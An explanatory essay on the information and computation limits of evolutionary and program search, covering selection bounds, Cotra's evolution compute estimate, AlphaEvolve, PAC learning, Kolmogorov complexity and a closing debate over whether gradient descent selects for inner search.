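The biologist Motoo Kimura and later Robert Worden derived limits on how fast selection can add information to a genome. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which adds at most three bits. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation. That is the total for the whole population, because all useful mutations compete for the same births and deaths.

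The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 that a population can gain only about one bit per generation without sex, but on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits with it, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome with $10^8$ useful bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte limit failed because one death can remove many harmful mutations, according to LessWrong. If animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100, from one animal to the next. Removing the worse half of each generation therefore lowers the average by roughly 100 mutations. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes, which creates a new spread for selection to act on. Without sex, two good mutations that arise in different family lines can never come together, and one line eventually displaces the other.

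MacKay's model makes evolution look more effective than it is, because it assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently of the others and that the fittest half always survives. In nature, genes interact, and many deaths are accidents.

A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be if no gene mattered. Fixing $n$ bases for certain counts as $2n$ bits, and making a base slightly more likely counts as a fraction of a bit. The gain per generation is then at most

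$$k N C, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g,$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $x_g$ is the fraction of it with genotype $g$, and $w_g$ is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. The factor $k$ is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on both parents. When half the population has all the offspring, $w_g$ is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so $C$ is exactly one bit.

The early limits were equal to $C$, and this one is about $N$ times as high, because in a finite population some mutations spread by chance and weak selection only has to change their odds of spreading. Strong selection is much less efficient. If only the carriers of one new mutation could breed, that mutation would take over in a single generation, but each bit gained would use up a whole bit of $C$.

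Hledík and colleagues simulated weak selection on 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Each good version gave an advantage of only 1%. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit at any one gene, but 88 bits across all the genes, and used only 0.0012 bits of $C$ per generation.

With an effective population size of 10,000 and $C = 0.03$, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, this would add up to a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and because selection can change direction and undo earlier gains.

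These rates limit how many bits could separate humans from chimpanzees. Five million years at 20 years per generation is 250,000 generations, which gives at most 250,000 bits at one bit per generation, or 150 million at 600 bits per generation. The published estimates run from 48,000 to 125 million bits, so the 250,000-bit limit would rule out most of them and the 150-million-bit limit would rule out none.

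The gain accumulates over generations, which matters more to the search than which of these limits applies. At one bit per generation, a billion generations can yield a billion bits, whereas a blind search gains only one bit each time its total number of tries doubles.

A program can also contain more working parts than were selected for. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Scott Aaronson imagined software whose code is mostly produced by random processes, with a programmer setting only $K$ bits. Those bits can interact with the random ones so that nearly all the code does something. Yudkowsky accepted that the number of useful bases can grow faster than one bit per generation, but still thought copying errors would limit the total.

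### How much computation did evolution use?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in history had performed. She assumed that a typical animal was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs some $10^4$ floating-point operations per second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Over the $10^{16}$ seconds or so since neurons first evolved, this comes to

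$$10^4 \times 10^{21} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \approx 2^{136} \text{ operations}.$$

At a thousand elementary operations each, the total is about $2^{146}$.

This estimate leaves out the animals' environment, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. Cotra thought a learner would probably take more computation than its environment, and this would be true if the simulation were coarse. Doubling her estimate to include the environment would allow $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, somewhat less than a modern graphics card can perform.

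Simulating a detailed world could take far more computation. If each worm's surroundings took $10^{11}$ operations per second, the total would rise to about $10^{48}$ floating-point operations, or $2^{160}$. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary, so Cotra's figure is a shaky upper bound on the computation needed to evolve intelligence again. Still, both totals are far smaller than $2^{300}$, and simulating every molecule would be unnecessary if intelligence can evolve in a simpler world.

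### Was evolution lucky?

This assumes that evolution was reasonably likely to succeed. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, argues that it may not have been. The post conjectures that generally intelligent programs have a high Levin complexity and that the work of finding one grows exponentially with its length. Evolution would then have needed enormous luck. In an infinite universe such luck happens somewhere, and observers exist only where it did, so our existence is very weak evidence about how likely evolution was to succeed.

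The general point about observers is sound, but how much luck it can explain depends on the size of the universe. If the observable universe has about $10^{22}$ suitable planets, luck among them could account for up to 73 bits. With the 133 bits from the number of cells, the total is at most 206 bits, which is still very short for a genome. Luck could explain thousands of bits only if the universe were vastly larger than the part we can see. Many cosmologists think it is larger, perhaps infinite.

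Human intelligence appeared quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is a problem for the post's argument, because if success depends on several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the time available. The post therefore divides intelligence into a hard module, which appeared once by luck in an ape-like ancestor, and an easy module, which ordinary selection then improved rapidly. It predicts that nobody will be able to design a general intelligence from scratch, and that engineers would have to copy the hard module from the brain.

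That prediction now looks wrong. By 2026, neural networks trained from random weights, without any module copied from the brain, could write large pieces of software, prove new mathematical theorems and hold conversations on almost any subject. The largest training runs of 2025 used only about a thousand-trillionth of the computation that Cotra estimated for evolution.

These networks learned from text written by people, so they may have learned the hard module from text it helped produce. If so, the success of language models doesn't prove that the module was easy for evolution to find. But a module that gradient descent can recover from ordinary text is still computationally feasible to find. Some systems have also learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned to play chess and Go better than any human just by playing against itself, although games are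 a much narrower test.

The post had weaknesses even when it was new. One commenter observed that a problem can be exponentially hard in general but still manageable at the size that matters, and the author agreed. Another noted that chimpanzees already seem to have self-awareness and some understanding of other minds, which would put any hard step much earlier in evolution. The author later called the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

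### Programs that a language model proposes

A trained language model can serve as the proposal distribution for a program search, and it may find even a long program in a few tries.

A program of 5,000 bits is 625 characters at eight bits each, or about 200 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 93% on average, the chance of getting all 200 right is about $2^{-20}$, so the search takes about a million samples. At 80% per token, it would take $2^{64}$ samples. A blind search would take up to $2^{5000}$. These figures assume that only one version of the program works, but usually a great many do, which shortens the search further.

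AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines such a proposal distribution with a score. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write code that scores the results. Gemini language models propose edits, and the system runs the edited programs and puts some of the best into later prompts as examples to improve on. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, took millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can work on programs of hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples.

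At 320 bits a line, 200 lines come to 64,000 bits, while 4,000 samples are about $2^{12}$. The 64,000-bit figure may overstate what the search found, because much of the final program may come from the people who supplied the first version. But some results were new. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

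### Where the saved bits come from

The limit that Achille and Soatto proved on the speed-up from past data applies here too. For tasks with a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, the best possible speed-up satisfies

$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} = I(h : D),$$

where $h$ is the solution, $D$ is the training data and $I(h:D)$ is the algorithmic information they share. This is roughly the number of bits by which the shortest description of $h$ shrinks for someone who already has $D$.

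The formula can be derived from Levin search. Without the data, the search takes about $2^{K(h)}$ times as long as the solution takes to run. If programs can refer to the data, the factor falls to $2^{K(h|D)}$, where $K(h|D)$ is the length of the shortest description of $h$ given $D$. The ratio of the two factors is the speedup, $2^{I(h:D)}$. Solomonoff had this idea in the 1980s, and Achille and Soatto extend it from ordinary programs to probabilistic systems, including language models that reason in words.

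By this estimate, a model can reduce the number of tries needed to find a 5,000-bit solution with no shorter description to $2^{20}$ only if its training data share at least 4,980 bits of information with that solution. A real model may extract much less information than the data and solution share, and no one can calculate the shared amount exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

Achille and Soatto also estimate how the gain grows with the amount of data. They assume a version of Hilberg's law, a conjecture about human language by which two texts of $n$ tokens share an amount of information proportional to $n^\beta$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a solution that takes $T$ tokens of reasoning, training on $n$ tokens then gives

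$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} = T^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $T$ is 10,000, for instance, training on a million tokens saves 95 bits and training on a hundred million saves 99.5. No amount of data could save more than 100 bits on this solution. Longer solutions have higher limits, so more data continue to help with harder tasks.

Achille and Soatto use the word "savant" for a system that finds answers by brute force and learns nothing. They warn that people can mistake savantry for insight when benchmarks report accuracy without the computation used.

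The process that generates the tasks and training data also limits the speed-up. If $q$ is that process, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most $K(q)$, the length of the shortest program for $q$. Any amount of data from a process with a 1,000-bit description can therefore save at most 1,000 bits of search.

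## How does the environment limit what a search can learn?

Three limits that the environment places on a search are easy to confuse. The first is on how many candidates a search can tell apart, because a search can't learn more than its feedback contains, however much computation it has. The second is on the description length of the result. A search that involves no chance can't produce a program whose shortest description is longer than that of the search and its environment put together. The third is a minimum size for a learner before it has seen any data. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself.

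### How many examples a search needs

A search that gets $N$ pass-or-fail results can get at most $2^N$ different sequences of results. If the search is deterministic, each sequence leads to one output, so it can choose among at most $2^N$ candidates. To reach any of $2^{300}$ programs, it needs at least 300 results, and 300 are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining candidates. Blind search stops at the first pass, so $N$ tests can produce only $N+1$ different sequences.

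Other kinds of feedback carry more than one bit. A language model in training can get up to 17 bits from each token, whereas an agent that learns only whether it finished a day-long task gets at most one bit from the whole day.

Most tests fall between blind search and perfect halving. Suppose the examples are random questions, and the searcher keeps a program that answers all of them correctly. How many questions does it take to be confident that the program will also do well on new ones? The standard answer comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Call a program bad if it gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions wrong. A bad program answers $m$ random questions correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $|H|$ candidates, the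 chance that any bad one survives is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $2^{300}$ programs, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this gives

$$\frac{207.9 + 4.6}{0.01} \approx 21{,}000 \text{ examples}.$$

With that many examples, there is a 99% chance that any program that fits them all is right at least 99% of the time. Each extra bit of program length requires only 69 more examples but doubles the work of a blind search, so the search usually runs out of computation long before it runs out of data. Even a program of 48,000 bits, Smith's smallest estimate for what separates humans from chimpanzees, would need just 3.3 million examples.

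The bound assumes that some candidate answers every question correctly. If even the best one makes mistakes, the searcher has to estimate error rates instead of rejecting each candidate at its first error, and estimating them all to within one percentage point takes about 1.1 million examples. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be far more than necessary. For a network with 4.8 trillion bits of weights, the bound is 330 trillion examples, but real networks learn well from many fewer. One reason is that the bound treats all settings of the weights alike, while training favors some over others.

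With too few examples, a large search finds programs that fit by luck. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a program that in effect guesses has a $2^{-100}$ chance of getting them all right, so among $2^{300}$ such programs about $2^{200}$ will have perfect scores. The data can't distinguish these from a program that can actually answer such questions. More computation makes this worse, because we can be fairly sure that a perfect score isn't luck after trying a thousand programs, but not after trying $2^{300}$. Another 300 questions would eliminate nearly all of the guessing programs. But a program that is wrong 1% of the time still has a 1.8% chance of passing all 400, which is why the bound requires thousands of questions.

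Using fresh questions for the final check helps, as long as they give the search little information. If the searcher tests programs on these questions $k$ times and sees only "pass" or "fail" each time, the search can end in at most $2^k$ different programs, and the bound applies with $k$ in place of 300.

### Combining programs instead of choosing one

A learner that only has to make predictions can use all $2^{300}$ programs instead of choosing one. It answers each yes-or-no question with the most common answer among the programs that have made no errors so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so if one program is always right, the learner makes at most 300 mistakes. If it instead follows the first program on its list that has made no errors, a mistake may eliminate only that program, and the learner could make nearly $2^{300}$ mistakes.

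*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives similar bounds for learners that predict probabilities. Suppose a learner initially gives the process that generates the data a weight of $w$. If the learner averages over all its hypotheses, its total expected error over all time is at most $\ln(1/w)$, measured by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities. For a weight of $2^{-300}$, this bound is about 208. If the learner always follows the most probable hypothesis instead, the bound is $21/w$, or $21 \times 2^{300}$ for the same weight. That is a worst case, and such learners often do much better.

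Searches normally return one program, so the stronger guarantee doesn't apply to them. Averaging over $2^{300}$ programs would require running them all. Both guarantees also assume the true process is among the hypotheses, and Legg and colleagues warn that this kind of learning can fail dramatically when it isn't.

### Too little data or too little computation?

Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous post by a computer scientist, objects that three frames don't contain enough information. Three uncompressed frames of a million pixels each hold 72 million bits in total, surely far more than the equations of general relativity take, but very few of those bits distinguish one theory of gravity from another. Three positions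 of the apple give one measurement of its acceleration, which Newton's law fits as well as general relativity does.

The post's second and stronger objection is that the data may determine an answer that nobody has time to work out. For example, a map determines the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. More data wouldn't help with that. Missing data is a separate problem, because more computation wouldn't reveal what three frames leave out.

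### The shortest description of the result

The limit on description holds however much feedback a search gets. Yudkowsky explains it in *Complexity and Intelligence* with a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the one with the highest score. However intricate the winner looks, the program is a complete description of it, so the winner's Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the program's length. More generally, if a search $S$ without any randomness runs in an environment $E$ for $t$ steps and outputs $x$, then

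$$K(x) \le K(S) + K(E) + K(t) + c.$$

The term $K(t)$ is small if $t$ is a round number like $2^{100}$, and it disappears if the search has its own rule for stopping.

An organism with nothing to single it out takes up to 146 more bits to describe, because the description has to specify which of the $10^{44}$ organisms it is. For the same reason, a part can be more complex than the whole. Yudkowsky supposes that the laws of physics take about 500 bits, so that a 500-bit program could in principle produce the entire universe. A program that printed only the Earth would need vastly more bits, because it would also have to specify where in the universe the Earth is.

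Some people have used this limit to argue that an AI cut off from the outside world can't improve itself. Yudkowsky replies that they confuse complexity with ability. Random noise has the highest complexity, but adding random bits to a program doesn't make it better at anything. Conversely, a simulated universe with a 400-bit description might, with enough time and memory, contain a civilisation far more capable than the programmer who wrote it.

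A similar argument starts from the halting problem. Any program that can decide which programs of up to $N$ bits eventually stop must itself be at least about $N$ bits long. Most programs decide far fewer cases than this limit allows, so a longer program doesn't necessarily decide more.

Data with a short description can still be valuable if it takes a lot of computation to produce. Tromp's 167-bit program can in principle work out which of the first trillion numbers are prime, so a table of the results has almost no complexity of its own, but someone who needs the answers would much rather have the table than the program. The result of a long search is valuable in the same way, because whoever has it doesn't need to repeat the search.

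Yudkowsky also argues that looking at the stars can show you where in the universe you are, but can only teach you mathematics that you could also learn from a large enough simulation. That is true only for a learner with almost unlimited computation. A real learner can get a lot of mathematics from a textbook that condenses centuries of work, even if it could in principle have derived every theorem itself.

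### Self-play and random input

AlphaZero's training is a good test of the description limit. The rules of Go take perhaps a few thousand bits, and the training software perhaps a few million. The trained network's tens of millions of weights take up around a billion bits. But if all the random choices in training come from a generator with a 64-bit seed, anyone with the rules, the software and the seed can rebuild the network exactly. Its complexity is therefore at most a few million bits, even though it beats every human player.

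A program for perfect play that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game would be even shorter, but Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, so the program would never finish computing its first move. Self-play produced a network that finds very good moves in a fraction of a second, so the search mostly gained speed.

If a search uses real coin flips instead of a seed, their bits can add to the complexity of the result. Setting each of the network's initial weights by coin flips might add hundreds of millions of bits, but a different set of flips would probably lead to an equally good player. A million random changes to a genome as long as ours would add about 15 million bits to its description, though hardly any of the changes would help the organism.

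Random bits are useful when they are part of what the agent has to know. Suppose food is locked in a box whose 1,000-bit code was set by coin flips. A program that opens the box on the first try must contain the code, and a search can get the code only from the environment. The real world is full of such facts, including the positions of rivers, the words of a language and the dates of battles. A language model trained on trillions of tokens takes in an enormous number of them, so the description limit hardly restricts it.

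### Predicting every simple sequence

A learner doesn't need to contain such facts before it learns them, but Legg's theorem shows that no short program can learn everything. Every computable predictor fails on some sequence, hardly more complex than the predictor itself, in which each digit is the opposite of the one predicted. Legg notes that guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

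A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ needs at least about $n$ bits, and one of almost exactly that size exists. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that go on printing digits forever, and build $h$ into the predictor. After seeing $k$ digits, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ digits. It then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once $k$ is large enough, only the endless programs get that far, and the predictor stops making mistakes. Writing down $h$ takes at most about

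$$n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$$

bits, which is 318 for $n = 300$. The rest of the predictor adds a constant.

The difficulty is finding $h$. Legg proves that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. For any $n$ above it, the system contains no proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Otherwise a short program could go through all proofs until it found such a proof and then print the predictor, which would give the predictor a shorter description than the theorem allows. A search that accepts only programs with such a proof would therefore never accept any.

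These limits are less restrictive than they sound, because the sequences that require a complex predictor take extremely long to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can produce the $n$th digit in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe has performed about $2^{399}$ operations, so any sequence it has computed should meet this condition from about the 400th digit.

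But the short predictor is hopelessly slow. After $n$ digits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that matches. To learn a sequence from a 300-bit program, it must generally see at least 300 digits, and by then each prediction takes up to

$$2^{301} \times 2^{301} = 2^{602} \text{ steps}.$$

The theorem matters more for learners with limited time. Computing the opposite of each prediction takes barely longer than running the predictor, so every fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to compute. There is no reason to expect such a sequence in nature, but a rival might produce one. A poker player who has worked out an opponent's habits comes close to doing this.

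The theorem concerns the size of the learner before it sees any data, but most of the complexity of a trained network comes from the data. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that AI systems must become more complex, and so harder to interpret, as they improve, though some people conclude that it does.

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, conjectures something stronger: agents that can efficiently learn more kinds of goals must start out larger, and only slow evolutionary search or luck can supply the missing bits. If an agent needs $C$ bits and evolution finds them $R$ at a time by testing all $2^R$ combinations, he puts the cost at

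$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2^R \cdot \kappa \cdot \frac{C^2}{R},$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of testing an agent, per bit of its size. With 400 million bits, 30 at a time, a billion agents in parallel and 25 years to test a full-sized one, this comes to 170 million years. As in the block-by-block searches above, $R$ matters far more than the total length.

Raj doesn't prove the conjecture, which depends on a resource limit for "efficient" learning that he doesn't specify. The success of language models doesn't refute it, because he considers only agents that get no outside help, and language models get a great deal of help from human text.

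### Do simple environments produce only simple agents?

We can't predict from these limits how complex an agent a given environment will produce. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, proposes the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Seth defends a version in which complex behaviour and complex mechanisms serve to produce well-adapted responses to a variable environment.

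A variable environment may require many different responses without requiring a long program. An agent that has to repeat back any 300-bit number needs $2^{300}$ different responses, but one line of code can produce them all.

Bacteria provide some evidence for the thesis. Lyon writes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. The number is a less reliable guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

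Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos dispute how much the thesis explains. In a 2017 paper, they argue that the basic links between sensing and movement in animals may have evolved to cope with the complexity of the body itself. Organisms also partly make their own surroundings, a problem Bedau (1996) takes up in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, a response to Godfrey-Smith's book. To that extent, a complex environment may be the result of complex organisms as well as their cause.

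Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, put a version of the thesis into a mathematical model. A jellyfish can either swim briskly all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy, or flee only when it senses one. Let $p$ be the chance that a predator is present, $c_m$ the cost of missing it and $c_f$ the cost of fleeing for nothing. The model defines the complexity of the environment as

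$$\gamma = \frac{c_f(1-p)}{c_m\,p},$$

which is close to 1 when both mistakes matter about equally and close to 0 when only predators matter. If the sensor gives false alarms at rate $a$ and misses predators at rate $m$, using it pays when

$$\gamma(1-a) - m > \text{cost of the sensor},$$

with the cost measured in units of $c_m p$.

In one of the paper's examples, $\gamma$ is 0.86. A poor sensor that makes each kind of error 31% of the time then gives a benefit of $0.86 \times 0.69 - 0.31 = 0.28$, which far outweighs the burden of having the sensor. If predators become twice as deadly, $\gamma$ falls to 0.43 and the same sensor gives $-0.01$, so the jellyfish would do better to ignore it and keep swimming. A good sensor that makes each kind of error 7% of the time still gives 0.33. The poor sensor can also remain worthwhile if the jellyfish flees at weaker signals, which causes more false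 alarms but fewer misses.

The same change in the environment can therefore have opposite effects. Lineages with poor sensors may lose them, while those with good sensors evolve better ones, because mistakes have become more harmful. Even in a world with two situations and two possible actions, an agent's complexity depends on what evolved earlier as well as on the complexity of the environment.

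### Which environments reward general intelligence?

Programs trained on chess or Go become superhuman at the game but are useless for anything else, probably because nothing in the game rewards any other skill. The description limit doesn't explain this, since rules as short as those of chess or Go could describe a whole universe with intelligent inhabitants.

AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) argues that the training environment could be a serious obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It distinguishes how well a generally intelligent program would score in an environment from how easily training could reach such a program. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, few environments lead training towards general intelligence, even if generally intelligent programs would score best in many of them, because narrow skills improve the score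 sooner. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments lead training towards general intelligence.

Ngo's main evidence is that researchers repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence and then solved it with a narrow system. He also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years in their present bodies. He expects that most would never do advanced mathematics, since many species live alone or have no limbs suited to complex tools. This is only an intuition, and observer selection again makes the human example weak evidence about how likely such abilities are to evolve.

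One commenter objected that AI researchers had plenty of unsolved tasks, and that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator. Ngo answered that what matters is whether different environments would speed up progress, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power.

Another commenter pointed out that humans had to evolve language from nothing, while an AI can start with human text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, though he suspected that training on text alone might not produce reasoning. Text has since turned out to be an unusually easy path to broad ability, but developers also added training on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, so the choice of environment did matter. It is uncertain how much more the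 environment can contribute. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the idea that better training environments will push AI progress above its existing trend.

### Selection against unnecessary complexity

An environment can also limit complexity from above, because overly complex organisms fit it by luck. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, show this with an equation that evolution and learning have in common. If a fraction $x_i$ of a population has type $i$, with fitness $f_i$, its share in the next generation is

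$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the share of each type in place of the probability of a hypothesis, and the type's fitness in place of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest data. Two equally common types with fitnesses of 1 and 0.5 will make up two-thirds and one-third of the next generation. Similarly, if two equally likely hypotheses gave the data probabilities of 1 and 0.5, their updated probabilities will be two-thirds and one-third.

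In the main simulations, each organism uses a table of nine entries to turn a cue of three numbers into a response of three numbers. An organism's complexity is the number of nonzero entries in its table. The environment has an ideal table of the same kind, and apart from some noise, organisms are fitter the closer their responses are to those the ideal table would give. Each level of complexity starts with 2,000 random organisms, and selection acts for 1,000 generations without mutation.

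In any one generation, the fittest organism usually came from the most complex group. But the group that eventually took over was typically the one whose complexity matched the environment's. The most complex group had a different champion almost every time, because its members were fitting the latest cue and noise, and their fitness fell sharply in the next generation. The growth of a group is

$$\text{fitness of its current best member} \times \frac{\text{that member's share of the group before selection}}{\text{its share after selection}}.$$

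If the best member has a fitness of 0.9 and its share rises from 1% to 1.5%, the group's growth factor is only 0.6. Every shift towards a new best member reduces the group's growth in this way.

Simple groups did best at first, because random simple organisms are fitter on average than random complex ones. The simple groups gained a new advantage each time the ideal table changed. When it changed every 50 generations, the complex groups never had time to catch up, and selection favoured organisms simpler than their environment. Rapid change can thus favour simpler organisms, whereas a complex environment can favour more complex ones. The same patterns appeared with polynomials. With small neural networks, the selected complexity rose with the environment's complexity but didn't match it exactly.

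The close match may be partly due to how the simulations begin. An organism with nine entries would do as well as one with five if its four surplus entries were nearly zero, but hardly any of 2,000 random organisms are like that. Mutation could gradually shrink the surplus entries, which would reduce the disadvantage of complex organisms.

Rappeport and Nitzan also leave out arms races, in which the best response depends on what other organisms do. In self-play, the rules of Go stay the same while the opponent keeps improving, so a player that used to win may start to lose. Predators and prey can put similar pressure on each other, even in a simple, unchanging physical environment.

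## Why might selection not return the simplest program that works?

Selection can remove a lot of surplus complexity and still leave a program much longer than necessary. The human genome and the weights of language models probably both contain many unnecessary bits. To guarantee that it returns the shortest working program, a search would have to rule out every shorter one. This is generally impossible, because no algorithm can always determine which of the shorter programs will eventually stop.

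### Where a search starts and how it moves

Most searches stop at the first program that is good enough, and which program they find first depends on where they start and what steps they can take. Evolution makes small edits to genomes that already work, and every intermediate version has to survive. Suppose a simpler version of a gene would do the same job but differs from the present one in three places, and changing only one or two of them is fatal. All three changes would then have to arise in the same birth, which practically never happens. Even when mutation does supply a shorter gene, selection hardly favours it, because copying a few surplus bases is almost no burden to an animal.

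Evolved software has the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* describes how computer scientist Lee Spector's team shortened evolved programs after the search had finished. Some shrank to as little as 25% of their original size, and the shortened programs did better on new data. Spector warns that rewarding brevity during the search can delete code that is useless now but would have helped later, "so you get stuck." Schmidhuber's OOPS got stuck for a while in a milder way, when it kept extending its clumsy first program.

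Another approach is to bias mutations toward simplicity. Hector Zenil's team evolved artificial gene networks this way, and the networks reached their targets faster than with ordinary random mutations. Most experts doubt that natural evolution has such a bias, since nobody knows what mechanism in a cell could estimate complexity.

### Counting the longer programs

Even a search that draws strings at random, with no starting point, will often miss the shortest program. Suppose that program has 10 bits and the searcher draws 20-bit strings in a language that ignores anything after the end of a program. Any 10 bits can follow the program (the essay *From SLT to AIT* calls these "garbage bits"), so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strings begin with it. Only $2^7 = 128$ strings begin with a different working program of 13 bits, so the shorter program is eight times as likely to turn up.

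But if 100 different 13-bit programs work, they take up 12,800 strings between them. A searcher who stops at the first success then gets the shortest program 1,024 times in 13,824, or 7% of the time. More generally, if $N_k$ working programs are $k$ bits longer than the shortest, its chance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_k N_k/2^k}.$$

The shortest program is the likeliest single result, but it wins more than half the time only if the sum is below 1.

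### Shortest in which language?

Which of two solutions is simpler can depend on the language they are written in. If translation between two languages adds at most $c$ bits in either direction, the same solution is certain to be shorter in both only when the lengths in one language differ by more than $2c$. For two ordinary programming languages, $c$ may be 10,000 bits or more, so a solution that is nearly 20,000 bits longer than another in one language could in principle be shorter in the other.

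Neural networks offer an even wider choice of complexity measures. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats every measure of complexity as a description language. The number of parameters is one measure, and the size of the weights is a common proxy for another. A network with a few large weights may be simple by the first measure but complex by the second, so training that favours small weights doesn't necessarily favour few parameters or short code.

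Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, accept that simplicity depends on the language but don't consider this a defect. What a learner can learn also depends on how it represents its hypotheses, so they expect any useful measure of simplicity to depend on the representation too.

### Programs on a fixed budget

A search that penalizes running time may, by design, pass over the shortest program that works. For example, if a 40-bit program runs for $2^{40}$ steps and a 60-bit program does the same job in $2^{10}$, Levin search finds the longer one in phase 70 and stops, ten phases before the shorter one would have finished.

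Training a neural network usually sets a stricter limit, because the network performs a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output. Ivan Vendrov's 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses this fact to answer an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that, for tasks that require complicated behaviour, a program that lists the right response to every situation would be very long, while one that contains only a goal and a method of searching for good actions could be much shorter. They conclude that if training favours short programs, it should tend to produce networks that carry out their own searches.

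Vendrov replies that this describes human programmers better than gradient descent. Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program is often an explicit search. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. With 20 items, that takes about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average, whereas ordinary methods need fewer than 100 comparisons.

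Gradient descent adjusts a computation whose size the engineers have already fixed. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has 100 kilobytes of working memory and runs 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiply-and-add operations, for a total of 5 billion. If it searched over possible actions and used 50 million operations to evaluate each one, it could consider 100 actions and would have no operations left for anything else. A large collection of rules of thumb could use the same 5 billion operations to choose a good action directly. Training keeps whichever scores better, and the search's shorter description gives it little or no advantage.

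Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search may be the best option for a network there. Evolution does favor short programs, because a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. And the argument covers only programs that compare many candidates. A network could still pursue a goal as a thermostat does, by measuring how far it is from the target and correcting the difference.

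The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks "search" should mean general problem-solving. People solving a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and examine few complete solutions. If such methods work on a wide range of problems, a network could have enough computation to run them, and they might well be more compact than thousands of special rules. Vendrov answered that he wouldn't call a process that examines a few dozen candidates very search-like. They disagree partly about what "search" means, but Wentworth's point weakens the claim that searching takes too much computation.

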